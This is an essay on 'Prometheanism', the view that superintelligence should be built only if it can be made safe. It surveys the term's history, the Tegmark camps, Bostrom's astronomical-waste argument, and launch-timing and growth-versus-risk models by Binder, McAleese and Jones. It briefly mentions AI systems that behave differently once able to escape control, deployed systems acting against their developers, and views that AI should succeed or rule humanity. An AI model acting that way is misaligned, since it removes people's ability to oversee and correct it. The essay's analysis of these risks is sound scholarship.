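# Prometheanism and Superintelligence: Whether to Build It if It Can Be Made Safe, and How Fast

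## What Prometheanism means in the debate over superintelligence

Prometheanism is the view that humanity should build superintelligence if people can make it safe. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many who hold this view also hope progress stays slow enough for human safety research to keep up. The name comes from the Greek myth in which the Titan Prometheus steals fire from Olympus and gives it to humanity, and Zeus punishes him forever.

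### The history of the word

The political theorist John Dryzek popularised "Prometheanism" in *The Politics of the Earth* (1997), a book about the ways people talk about the environment. The Prometheans he describes value the Earth mainly for its use to humans and expect human invention to solve environmental problems. If a metal runs short, they look for a substitute, whereas a deep ecologist might ask whether people should mine it at all.

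The philosopher Ray Brassier gave the word a wider meaning in a 2013 talk in New York. He was answering a 2007 paper by Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who urged caution about remaking human beings with nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. According to Dreamflesh's *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*, Dupuy thought that the old religious systems had set limits to human life and given those limits a meaning, and that modern science threw out both. Brassier distrusted this view. He told his audience to be wary of anyone who tells them they are suffering for a reason, and he denied that technological catastrophes are an objection to the wish to foresee and control. The Dreamflesh essayist finds this reply weak, because Brassier refuses suffering for the sake of meaning but then seems to accept it for the sake of progress. The criticism seems fair. Brassier's Prometheanism also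 differs from the view about AI, because he defends overcoming limits in general and attaches no safety condition.

Günther Anders had drawn a darker lesson from the same myth in 1956. His "Promethean gap" is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel about its effects. His extreme example was the atomic bomb, which an aircrew could drop though nobody could properly picture what it did. He wrote that utopians cannot make the things they imagine, and that modern people have the reverse problem. The gap is a good reason to make building superintelligence conditional on safety, because if builders are bad at foreseeing what their inventions do, their confidence is weak evidence that those inventions are safe.

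"Prometheanism" has no settled meaning in writing about AI. CounterPunch's *Bezos Stole the Fire, Nobody's Home to Notice* (2026) reports with some dread that Jeff Bezos called his new AI venture Prometheus, but the name doesn't imply a position on safety. Triple Ampersand (2025) criticizes "the Prometheanism of Silicon Valley", an outlook that treats the conditions of life as limits to overcome. *Máquinas poderosas*, a September 2026 article in the Brazilian magazine Veja about calls for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others, retells the Prometheus myth as a warning against pursuing progress regardless of the consequences. Here the word has only the conditional meaning given in the opening sentence.

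### The basic terms

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, defines superintelligence as intelligence vastly beyond human intelligence in every cognitive domain that matters. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, virologists and lawyers at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't, because it can only play chess.

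Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list and the system strikes off patients, it has followed the instruction without achieving what the hospital wanted. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that more intelligence would not necessarily help, because people could build a very capable system with practically any goal. *Artificial Will* calls this the orthogonalist approach and contrasts it with a "neo-rationalist" school of philosophers that includes Brassier. Brassier, who defended Prometheanism by name, therefore belongs to a different school from Bostrom, who did much to make alignment a public worry.

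Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that never ended. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. It could last a month or twenty years. People who expect a short takeoff usually argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each improvement will speed up the next. Haggstrom traces this idea, called recursive self-improvement, to the mathematicians I.J. Good and Ray Solomonoff. Researchers can find a fault in one system and correct it in its successor if takeoff lasts twenty years, but they may not get that chance if it lasts a month.

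The last pair of terms comes from ethics. On the person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by its effects on people who already exist, while on the impersonal view the lives of all possible future people count as well. Suppose a superintelligence that could cure the diseases of old age is delayed by thirty years. A seventy-year-old woman would probably die before she could benefit from it, and a great many living people are in her position. This matters greatly on the person-affecting view. Her loss still counts on the impersonal view, but it is tiny compared with the loss of all the future lives that would never exist if a hasty launch led to extinction.

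### Three readings of the condition

People who say "build it if it can be made safe" may agree on much less than they think, because "safe" can mean safe in principle, safe enough to be worth the risk, or shown to be safe before it is built.

"Safe in principle" means that some workable method of alignment exists, whether or not anyone has found it. This condition is weak enough that anyone who thinks alignment is very hard but possible can accept it. It requires a Promethean today to find out whether the problem has a solution and to fund the search. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the task to the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, and holds that a safety effort of that size would be expensive but entirely affordable. The same post holds that clear evidence that alignment is impossible would make an enforced pause the only rational course. Without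 such evidence, the condition does little to settle how fast to build, because a laboratory chief who is racing and a campaigner who wants a thirty-year halt could both sincerely say that superintelligence is safe in principle.

Safe enough to be worth the risk is a claim about expected value, and it turns the question into one of timing. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Let *p* be the catastrophe probability, meaning the chance that launching superintelligence now kills everyone or does comparable harm. Let *r* be the rate of safety progress, the share by which *p* falls in a year of safety work, and let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly risk run while waiting. Suppose a person cares only about living to see a launch that goes well. Launching now gives her a chance of 1 − *p*. Waiting one year gives her (1 − *h*)(1 − (1 − *r*)*p*). She should stop waiting once

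*p* ≤ *h* / (*h* + *r* − *hr*).

Suppose the probability of catastrophe, *p*, starts at 20%, safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, and she has a 1% chance of dying each year. The threshold for launching is then about 9.2%, so she should wait eight years, when *p* will have fallen to about 8.6%. Waiting raises her chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 84%.

On the impersonal view, the hazard is the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity, rather than the rate of ordinary deaths. If that risk is 0.1%, the threshold drops to about 1% and the wait grows to twenty-nine years. The two cases assume the same technology and differ only in whose losses from delay they count.

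So a Promethean who reads the condition this way has to support safety work now, try to measure how quickly it is lowering the risk, and be ready to launch while some risk remains. Bostrom reasons similarly when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. This position faces two serious difficulties. The first is that nobody has measured *p* or *r* nearly precisely enough for the calculation. Haggstrom argues from this uncertainty that no one can identify the last safe moment to stop, so people will stop too early or too late, and he much prefers too early. The second difficulty is an objection about consent, which applies even if the calculation favours launching. In the discussion under Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), one commenter calls it grossly immoral to expose others to extreme risks, without asking them,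 based on a naive utilitarian calculation made on their behalf.

Requiring that superintelligence be shown to be safe beforehand puts the burden of proof on the builder. Tegmark, a physicist, compares this to the rules for medicines in the United States, where a company may not sell a drug until it has gone through clinical trials and independent experts have approved it. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written by a critic, describes a similar attitude among "techno-cautious" longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. They want to be very sure that advanced AI will lead to utopia and will not annihilate its makers. A Promethean of this kind would be horrified by the 8.6% launch in the example above, and should oppose any attempt at superintelligence today. She should work out what would count as evidence of safety, and can still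 favour AI for science and medicine in the meantime.

The medical comparison is weak in one respect. A drug trial begins with a few volunteers, and a failure harms only them, but one of the main disagreements about superintelligence is whether it can be tested that way. If a system behaves differently once it is strong enough to escape control, tests on weaker systems may prove little. A commenter under Tegmark's post, who leans towards building, finds it deeply implausible that superintelligence is "one-shot", with nothing to learn from the models that come just before it. If he is right, the demand for proof is a high standard that builders could one day meet; otherwise it may amount to a permanent ban.

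### The rival positions

Prometheans share a goal with the people who want to build as fast as possible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as representative of that camp, but it analyses only one text per group, so it describes Andreessen's outlook more than his allies'. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he counts regulation and fear among the obstacles. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a looser online movement, wants to speed up artificial general intelligence by any means necessary and to stop any one party or government from controlling the process, according to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023). A Promethean can agree with nearly all of Andreessen's hopes but disagrees with him about what happens by default. Andreessen sees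 stagnation as the danger and expects good results to follow from growth, whereas the Promethean thinks that a good result depends on solving alignment and that growth alone will not solve it.

Other people think humanity should never build superintelligence, however safe it looks. Many supporters of a halt do not hold this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt now and leave building for later. Never building superintelligence would mean giving up whatever it could have done. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a version of this objection to a proposed treaty to ban the technology. It argues that a system that could help design a deadly virus might also help design a universal vaccine, and that hampering AI could block tools against asteroids or the collapse of supply chains. But a ban on superintelligence need not cover every AI system that designs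 vaccines, so the objection applies only to threats that weaker AI could not handle.

Some people want AI to be humanity's successor. An openly hostile article in Mind Matters (2026) attributes to the philosopher Nick Land the view that capitalism is uniquely suited to bring about human extinction in favour of an artificial superintelligence. Palladium argues that e/acc amounts to the same position if one takes the idea of general AI seriously, but this is the magazine's inference, and many people who want fast progress expect to survive and benefit from it. Among those who welcome an AI independent of human control, some expect a superintelligent being to discover the correct morality unaided, and others think that anything smarter than humans has earned the right to rule them. Neither group needs alignment in the Promethean's sense. Prometheanism still has an awkward link to Land, who inspired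 Brassier, as O’Sullivan notes in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*.

The successor view can also affect how a Promethean weighs the risk of extinction. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 post about strategy, lists reasons why failure might be less bad than pessimists fear. One reason is that whatever replaced humanity could be an interesting successor species with moral value of its own. Someone who accepts this will tolerate a higher risk of extinction than someone who doesn't, even if both call themselves Prometheans and give the same estimate of the risk.

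The critical AI scholars whom Oldenburg and Papyshev describe are concerned with present surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias, and they decline to argue about speculative futures, including whether to build superintelligence. Haggstrom says that some critics think AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, while others think it is becoming too smart. Only people who take the second possibility seriously have reason to consider Prometheanism.

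### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wrote his post because he thought decision-makers were missing a split inside the AI safety community. His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically call superintelligence inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result could be uncontrollable or could disempower or kill everyone. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary company commitments, while Camp B tends towards binding safety standards. He tells the camps apart by whether they support a 2025 public statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until people can build it safely and the public wants it. Tegmark offered the statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

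He is not a neutral observer, since he was recruiting signatures in the same post. Refusing to sign is also an imperfect test. A commenter who works at OpenAI wrote that he supports thoughtful regulation but would not sign, because nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means or what counts as working towards it, and because he expects a prohibition to drive development into secrecy.

The conditional view fits badly into either camp. Camp A, as Tegmark describes it, argues from inevitability, but a Promethean need not believe that superintelligence is inevitable. She thinks that building it is a good choice under a certain condition, which implies that people could choose not to. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, has urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the method is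 left to discuss. He also believes that the technology can give humanity a good future. Together, these views are close to Prometheanism, and they do not fit obviously into Camp A.

Camp B includes people with opposite aims. Commenters soon pointed out that "never build it" and "don't build it until it can be done safely" both count as not racing, and one of them labelled the two groups B1 and B2. A Promethean who wants proof of safety first belongs in B2. One who thinks the risk is already worth taking may belong in Camp A. One who holds only that superintelligence is safe in principle could belong in either camp, depending on whether she thinks anyone can stop the race.

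*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, offers a division that suits the conditional view better. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build aligned superintelligence later, from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The post's author, a self-described alignment pessimist, considers the plans compatible and thinks Plan 1 gets far too little money. A Promethean can back both. One commenter objected that the plans directly trade off, because people who have given up on stopping the race and trust their own safety work will want to race faster. That seems right about some of the people working on Plan 2, but it is no reason for a Promethean to withhold support from Plan 1.

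Commenters on Tegmark's post disagreed about whether B1 and B2 differ in practice. Several saw no difference in what the two groups should recommend now, and one added that bans can be lifted, so "never" is not really an option. Another suspected that people who want superintelligence eventually would refuse to support measures that would rule it out for good. The disagreement would become concrete when someone had to draft a treaty, because the drafters would have to decide whether to include an exit condition, a statement of what must be true before the halt ends.

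## Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters more than speed

How long a halt on superintelligence should last depends on how much is lost with each year of waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care far more about safety than about speed, even though the loss from delay is huge. A civilisation with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people, so every year before that happens is a year of good lives that nobody gets to live. The paper is about advanced technology in general and barely touches on AI, but the reasoning also applies to superintelligence, which could plausibly bring the rest of that technology with it.

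### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimates that it has about 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that machines built around one star with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷. That is enough to simulate 10²⁵ people per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster at once. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second of delay.

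Bostrom gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He also mentions a far larger estimate by Milan Cirkovic, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but doesn't rely on it because no known technology comes close to using resources that efficiently.

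The simulated and biological figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, but Bostrom thinks this doesn't matter because both are huge. He does assume that the lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy too. A reader who cares about friendship or character as well as pleasure can accept both assumptions.

### Why safety comes first anyway

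Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, even if a single second is worth ten trillion lives, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. If the future lasts one billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as reaching that future ten million years sooner. Bostrom himself equates one percentage point with a delay of "over 10 million years".

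By Bostrom's estimate for simulated people, a twenty-year delay loses about 2 × 10³⁷ possible lives. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves about 10⁴³ in expectation, half a million times as many. He therefore simplifies the utilitarian's goal to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

Bostrom's argument doesn't support people who never want to build superintelligence. A ban that kept humanity from ever reaching advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he wants to avoid. His argument supports waiting only as long as waiting makes eventual success more likely. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but later writers often use it for the cost of extinction.

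The weakest part of the argument is its treatment of time. Bostrom says that it can accommodate "some degree" of discounting, meaning that later lives count for less, but the ten-million-year figure holds only if the discount rate is tiny. If a life counts for 1% less with every year that it lies in the future, a year's delay reduces the value of the future by about 1%, and one percentage point of risk reduction justifies waiting about one year instead of ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, though Bostrom concedes in a footnote that they may have to compromise on it once they consider infinite numbers of people.

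### From safety first to a launch date

Delaying superintelligence prolongs the background hazard, which an aligned superintelligence might remove. Without this hazard, and without discounting, delay would lose so little value that humanity should apparently wait until superintelligence is perfectly safe.

In 2021 Binder built a deliberately bare model of this trade-off. Humanity runs some yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, and can launch a superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and the other dangers end. If it isn't, everyone dies. The only aim is to make the good ending as likely as possible. As Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises the model, the best time to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background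 hazard. (His own 2026 calculation concerns people alive today, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.)

Suppose that both rates are constant. Keep *h* for the background hazard, but let *p*₀ be the catastrophe probability today and *r* a continuous rate of safety progress. The chance of surviving until year *t* and then launching successfully is

exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)).

Let *p* be the risk that remains at some moment. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a good launch at the proportional rate *rp*/(1 − *p*), and it costs *h*. These are equal at the continuous version of the earlier threshold,

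*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*),

and the risk reaches that level after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*) years.

In an illustrative case, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the starting risk is 50%, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year. The continuous rate *r* is then 0.223, because exp(−0.223) is 0.8. Humanity should wait about 21 years and launch when the remaining risk is about 0.45%. In the first year, safety work lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, while waiting adds only a 0.1% chance of extinction from something else. By year 21, another year of work would remove only about 0.09 percentage points of risk, which is less than the background hazard of waiting that year. Waiting 21 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 97.5%, and most of the remaining 2.5% comes from the background hazard over those years.

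If the future lasts a billion years, delaying superintelligence by a year wastes one billionth of it. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes means an expected loss a million times larger. So the impersonal case for launching superintelligence before it is perfectly safe comes almost entirely from those other risks.

The launch date is correspondingly sensitive to the background hazard. With the other inputs unchanged:

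| Background hazard per year | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 31 years | 0.045% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 21 years | 0.45% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 11 years | 4.3% | 86% |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 18% | 65% |

The starting risk has little effect on how long to wait. If it were 90% instead of 50%, the first wait in the example would grow from 21 years to less than 24, and the risk at launch would be the same. Two people who strongly disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be today could therefore favour nearly the same launch date, provided they agree about how fast safety work reduces the danger.

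Binder draws two further conclusions that need qualifying. The first is that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch a superintelligence, however dangerous it is. Such a hazard guarantees eventual extinction, so even a 10% chance of success is better than none. This follows only because the model assigns no value to an ordinary human future. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect about another thousand years without superintelligence, and the model treats those years as no better than immediate extinction. A thousand years of civilisation is negligible only if one accepts something like Bostrom's cosmic figures.

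Binder also considers selfish launchers. A government that fears a nuclear attack cares more about its own survival than humanity's, so it faces a higher hazard and will tolerate more AI risk. With a hazard of 1%, it would launch once the AI risk fell to 4.3%, while humanity should wait until it fell to 0.45%. Suppose a new safety technique, freely published, cuts the risk from 6% to 3%. The government launches at once, though humanity would do better to wait another eight and a half years. Binder infers that spreading safety techniques can increase existential risk. But without the technique, this government would have launched about eighteen months later at a risk of 4.3%, so the technique has made its launch safer. Publication does harm only if somebody would have used those eighteen months to stop the government or persuade it to wait.

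### What the two rates might be

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to put realistic numbers on both sides. He separates state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, such as launching superintelligence, which come all at once with a dangerous transition. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, he estimates that all state risks together come to about 0.003% a year.

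His figures for AI are guesses, and he says they are very uncertain. He puts the risk from a superintelligence created in 2022 at 50%. That is between Ord's 10% for the whole century, which allows for a serious safety effort, and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible if nobody had done any alignment work. He then supposes that each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so solving the problem takes about fifty years. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

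McAleese concludes that state risk alone would permit a delay of a thousand years. But a state risk of 0.003% a year adds up to about 3% over that time, which is not negligible, and he estimates that delay brings no further benefit after the first fifty years.

McAleese takes the danger from other new technologies more seriously. His total for engineered pandemics and other human-made step risks is about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, an aligned system could help humanity through the other steps, so humanity might face one dangerous step instead of several. He therefore suggests that hurrying might reduce total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI's or growing.

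The best timing seems to depend on how much each risk changes with an extra year of waiting, not on the totals for the century. Spread evenly, an 8% risk per century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far below the one-point reduction that McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. Hurrying makes sense only if the other dangers are concentrated in a period that a faster launch would pre-empt, or if alignment research is much less productive than he thinks. He also discusses Bostrom's alternative of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If people could delay engineered pathogens as well as AI, they could have more time for alignment research without being exposed to the pathogens for longer.

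The background hazard may also include AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that already runs powerful systems while it does safety research. A deployed system can act against its developers' intentions, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has to do so. Pausing at that stage prevents the danger of building something stronger, but not the danger from systems already in use. The hazard of waiting could therefore be very different with today's technology than one step short of superintelligence, and a single value of *h* can't represent both.

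The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate because, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a judgement that a twelve-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a fall of nearly half. If safety work could continue at that rate, the wait in the worked example would shrink from 21 years to about nine. McAleese's estimate is a drop from 50% to 49% in the first year, a fall of only 2%. If the remaining risk kept falling by 2% a year, the wait would grow to about 117 years, and the risk at launch would be 4.7%.

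The shape of the decline in risk matters as much as its initial speed. McAleese assumes a straight line, with risk falling by one percentage point a year until none is left. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the best policy is to wait all fifty years and launch at zero risk. If risk instead falls exponentially, starting at the same pace, it never reaches zero, and the best policy is to wait more than twice as long for a worse result. McAleese defends the straight line by arguing that a growing number of researchers, working on systems increasingly like the final one, might offset the tendency to solve the easy problems first. That is possible, but alignment might also stay unsolved until someone finds the right idea, in which case neither curve would fit. Prometheans should conclude from these models that measuring safety progress is urgent, and should be suspicious of anyone who offers a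 launch date.

### People who may never exist

In Bostrom's argument, it is a loss when a possible person never comes into existence. People who hold the person-affecting view reject this because nobody exists to suffer the loss.

Bostrom addresses this objection in the 2003 paper. He first supposes that nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space. Sudden extinction would then cut about forty years from each of some six billion lives, the world's population at the time. He considers this loss broadly similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would no longer outrank everything else.

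He then argues that some people now alive might live long enough after all, because medicine could learn to halt ageing. Technology forecasts have been so unreliable, he says, that a probability below 1% would be overconfident. Those people could gain billions of subjective years of life, so even a 1% chance is worth a great deal. They would lose this benefit if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against safety, whereas a utilitarian who counts everyone can always choose safety.

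Bostrom notes that any large decision changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different policies lead to entirely different sets of future people. Hardly any particular future person is better or worse off for the choice, so it doesn't help to reply that future people will exist anyway and therefore deserve a place in the calculation.

The objection therefore doesn't change the structure of the timing problem, but it makes waiting worse. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, include both sides of the disagreement in their aims for policy. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, and preferably soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it. They say the weight each aim gets depends on the values of whoever is judging.

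Defenders of the impersonal view can appeal to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One war kills 99% of humanity and another kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people. If most of the difference lies in the future that would never happen, possible people must count for something. The example is persuasive but not decisive, because total extinction would also end every culture and leave every human project unfinished. People alive now can care about those losses without counting anyone who might have been born. But the losses don't obviously grow with the number of habitable stars, so this weaker reason for fearing extinction wouldn't justify a delay of anything like ten million years.

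### Tiny chances and the danger that remains

The argument is also somewhat suspicious because its stakes are so large that any chance of success, however small, would justify acting. Bostrom's billion-year future contains about 10⁴⁵ possible lives. A project that cut existential risk by one trillionth would then save 10³³ lives in expectation, and a utilitarian should apparently fund it before saving a billion people from certain death. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Nobody can tell a one-trillionth reduction from no reduction, so the argument would favour whoever describes the largest possible future.

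This is a serious objection to using Bostrom's figures to choose between charities. It is a much weaker objection to the timing argument, where the probabilities are large. In the worked example, waiting cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 50% to under half of one per cent. The size of the future also cancels out, so multiplying the value of success by a million does not change the best launch date. A person who finds 10⁴⁵ lives absurd can still use the formula, provided she thinks a good long-term future is worth much more than the years spent waiting for it.

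The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that last assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts utilitarian arithmetic for the sake of argument and asks what happens if humanity faces the same existential risk in every century. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth four times the value of one century, because humanity probably won't last long. If it is 0.1%, the expected future is worth nearly a thousand times as much as one century. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain one century's worth of value, since later centuries would be just as risky. Reducing it by a trillionth would gain a trillionth of a century's value, which may be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

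The argument is somewhat stronger if each century is better than the last. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, counting from the present, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% a century, but nearly 50,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2%. This is awkward for Bostrom's followers, because the more dangerous they think the world is, the less they gain by making one century safer.

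The obvious reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that humanity faces a high risk for a few centuries and then a very low one if it gets through. That would restore the enormous value of surviving now, but Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports the hypothesis. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he finds the arguments for it that don't appeal to AI too weak.

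Binder and McAleese do appeal to AI. Both assume that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers, and the launch date depends on this assumption. Suppose that some hazard *g* continues after a successful launch, and that each year of life is then *k* times as good as a year before it. If a year's value while waiting counts too, the best risk at which to launch becomes

*p* = (*h* − *g*/*k*) / (*h* + *r*).

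If superintelligence only halves the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% and makes life no better, humanity should wait about 24 years instead of 21 and launch at half the previous risk. If it leaves the hazard unchanged and makes life no better, no launch with any risk is worthwhile. If it makes life a hundred times better, the answer is nearly the original one even if the hazard doesn't fall. So to answer Thorstad, a Promethean needs reason to think that superintelligence would make the world much safer or life much better, but she doesn't have to prove that it would make the world permanently safe.

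## Charles Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

Binder's model gives no value to an ordinary human future and leaves out how much better life would be after a successful launch. The Stanford economist Charles Jones puts numbers on both. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth is worth. To answer, he uses the kind of value-of-life estimate that American agencies use to set safety policy.

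### How long to run the AI

Suppose a planner can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*. While it runs, it has a constant chance *δ* each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Then she switches it off, growth stops, and the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner therefore maximises the chance of survival times the quality of a year of life afterwards:

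exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*)).

Here *c*₀ is consumption today and *u* is the utility function, which turns a person's yearly consumption into a score for how good her year is. Death scores zero. Jones uses a form that is common in macroeconomics:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1.

The curvature, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the score, so the score for a person's year can rise without limit. When *γ* is 2, a person who is twice as rich gets a quarter as much from another dollar, and her score cannot exceed the ceiling *ū*, however rich she becomes.

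Jones sets the ceiling from the value Americans place on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If consumption today counts as 1 and the curvature is 2, a year of life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth.

The planner should run the AI until

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*,

where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today, and it rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of another dollar.

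Jones's working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), considers growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years at 10% growth, and the cumulative risk by then is about 4%.

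| Curvature | Best running time | Consumption at the end | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. With 10% growth, the cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

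Jones favours a curvature above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that, with a curvature of 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that their cautious results fail only if utility has no ceiling. With a ceiling and realistic aversion to risk, their planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction and might refuse to build transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated.

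In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden relays an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell: unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it did a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy. A superintelligence would presumably invent many more of them, so the ceiling might rise.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's other model, the AI can't be switched off, so the planner must either launch it permanently or never launch it. Launching it carries a single, immediate chance of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

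At a curvature of 2 the sums are short. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. Without AI, the future is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone already lived at the ceiling, and the second is the shortfall because they don't. Growth of 10% shrinks the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, so the future is worth 341.7. A launch is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Halving the death rate changes the first term to 7/0.015 and raises the value of the future to 458, so the planner will accept a risk of up to 29%.

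| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or more, then, infinite wealth justifies less risk than a halved death rate does. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption soon runs up against the ceiling, but a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting. Halving deaths with no extra growth at all would justify a risk of about 26%. (Longer life is also the main gain in Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today.)

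The 29% figure seems too high as a guide to superintelligence, because Jones assumes that mortality never improves without the AI. Ordinary medicine will probably make some progress, and weaker AI systems may help. If together they cut the death rate to 0.75%, the tolerable risk from a launch that cuts it to 0.5% falls to about 18%. But Trammell's objection could raise the figures based on growth alone. If new inventions immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the planner would accept a 17% risk for 10% growth, instead of 4.9%, even with no change in mortality.

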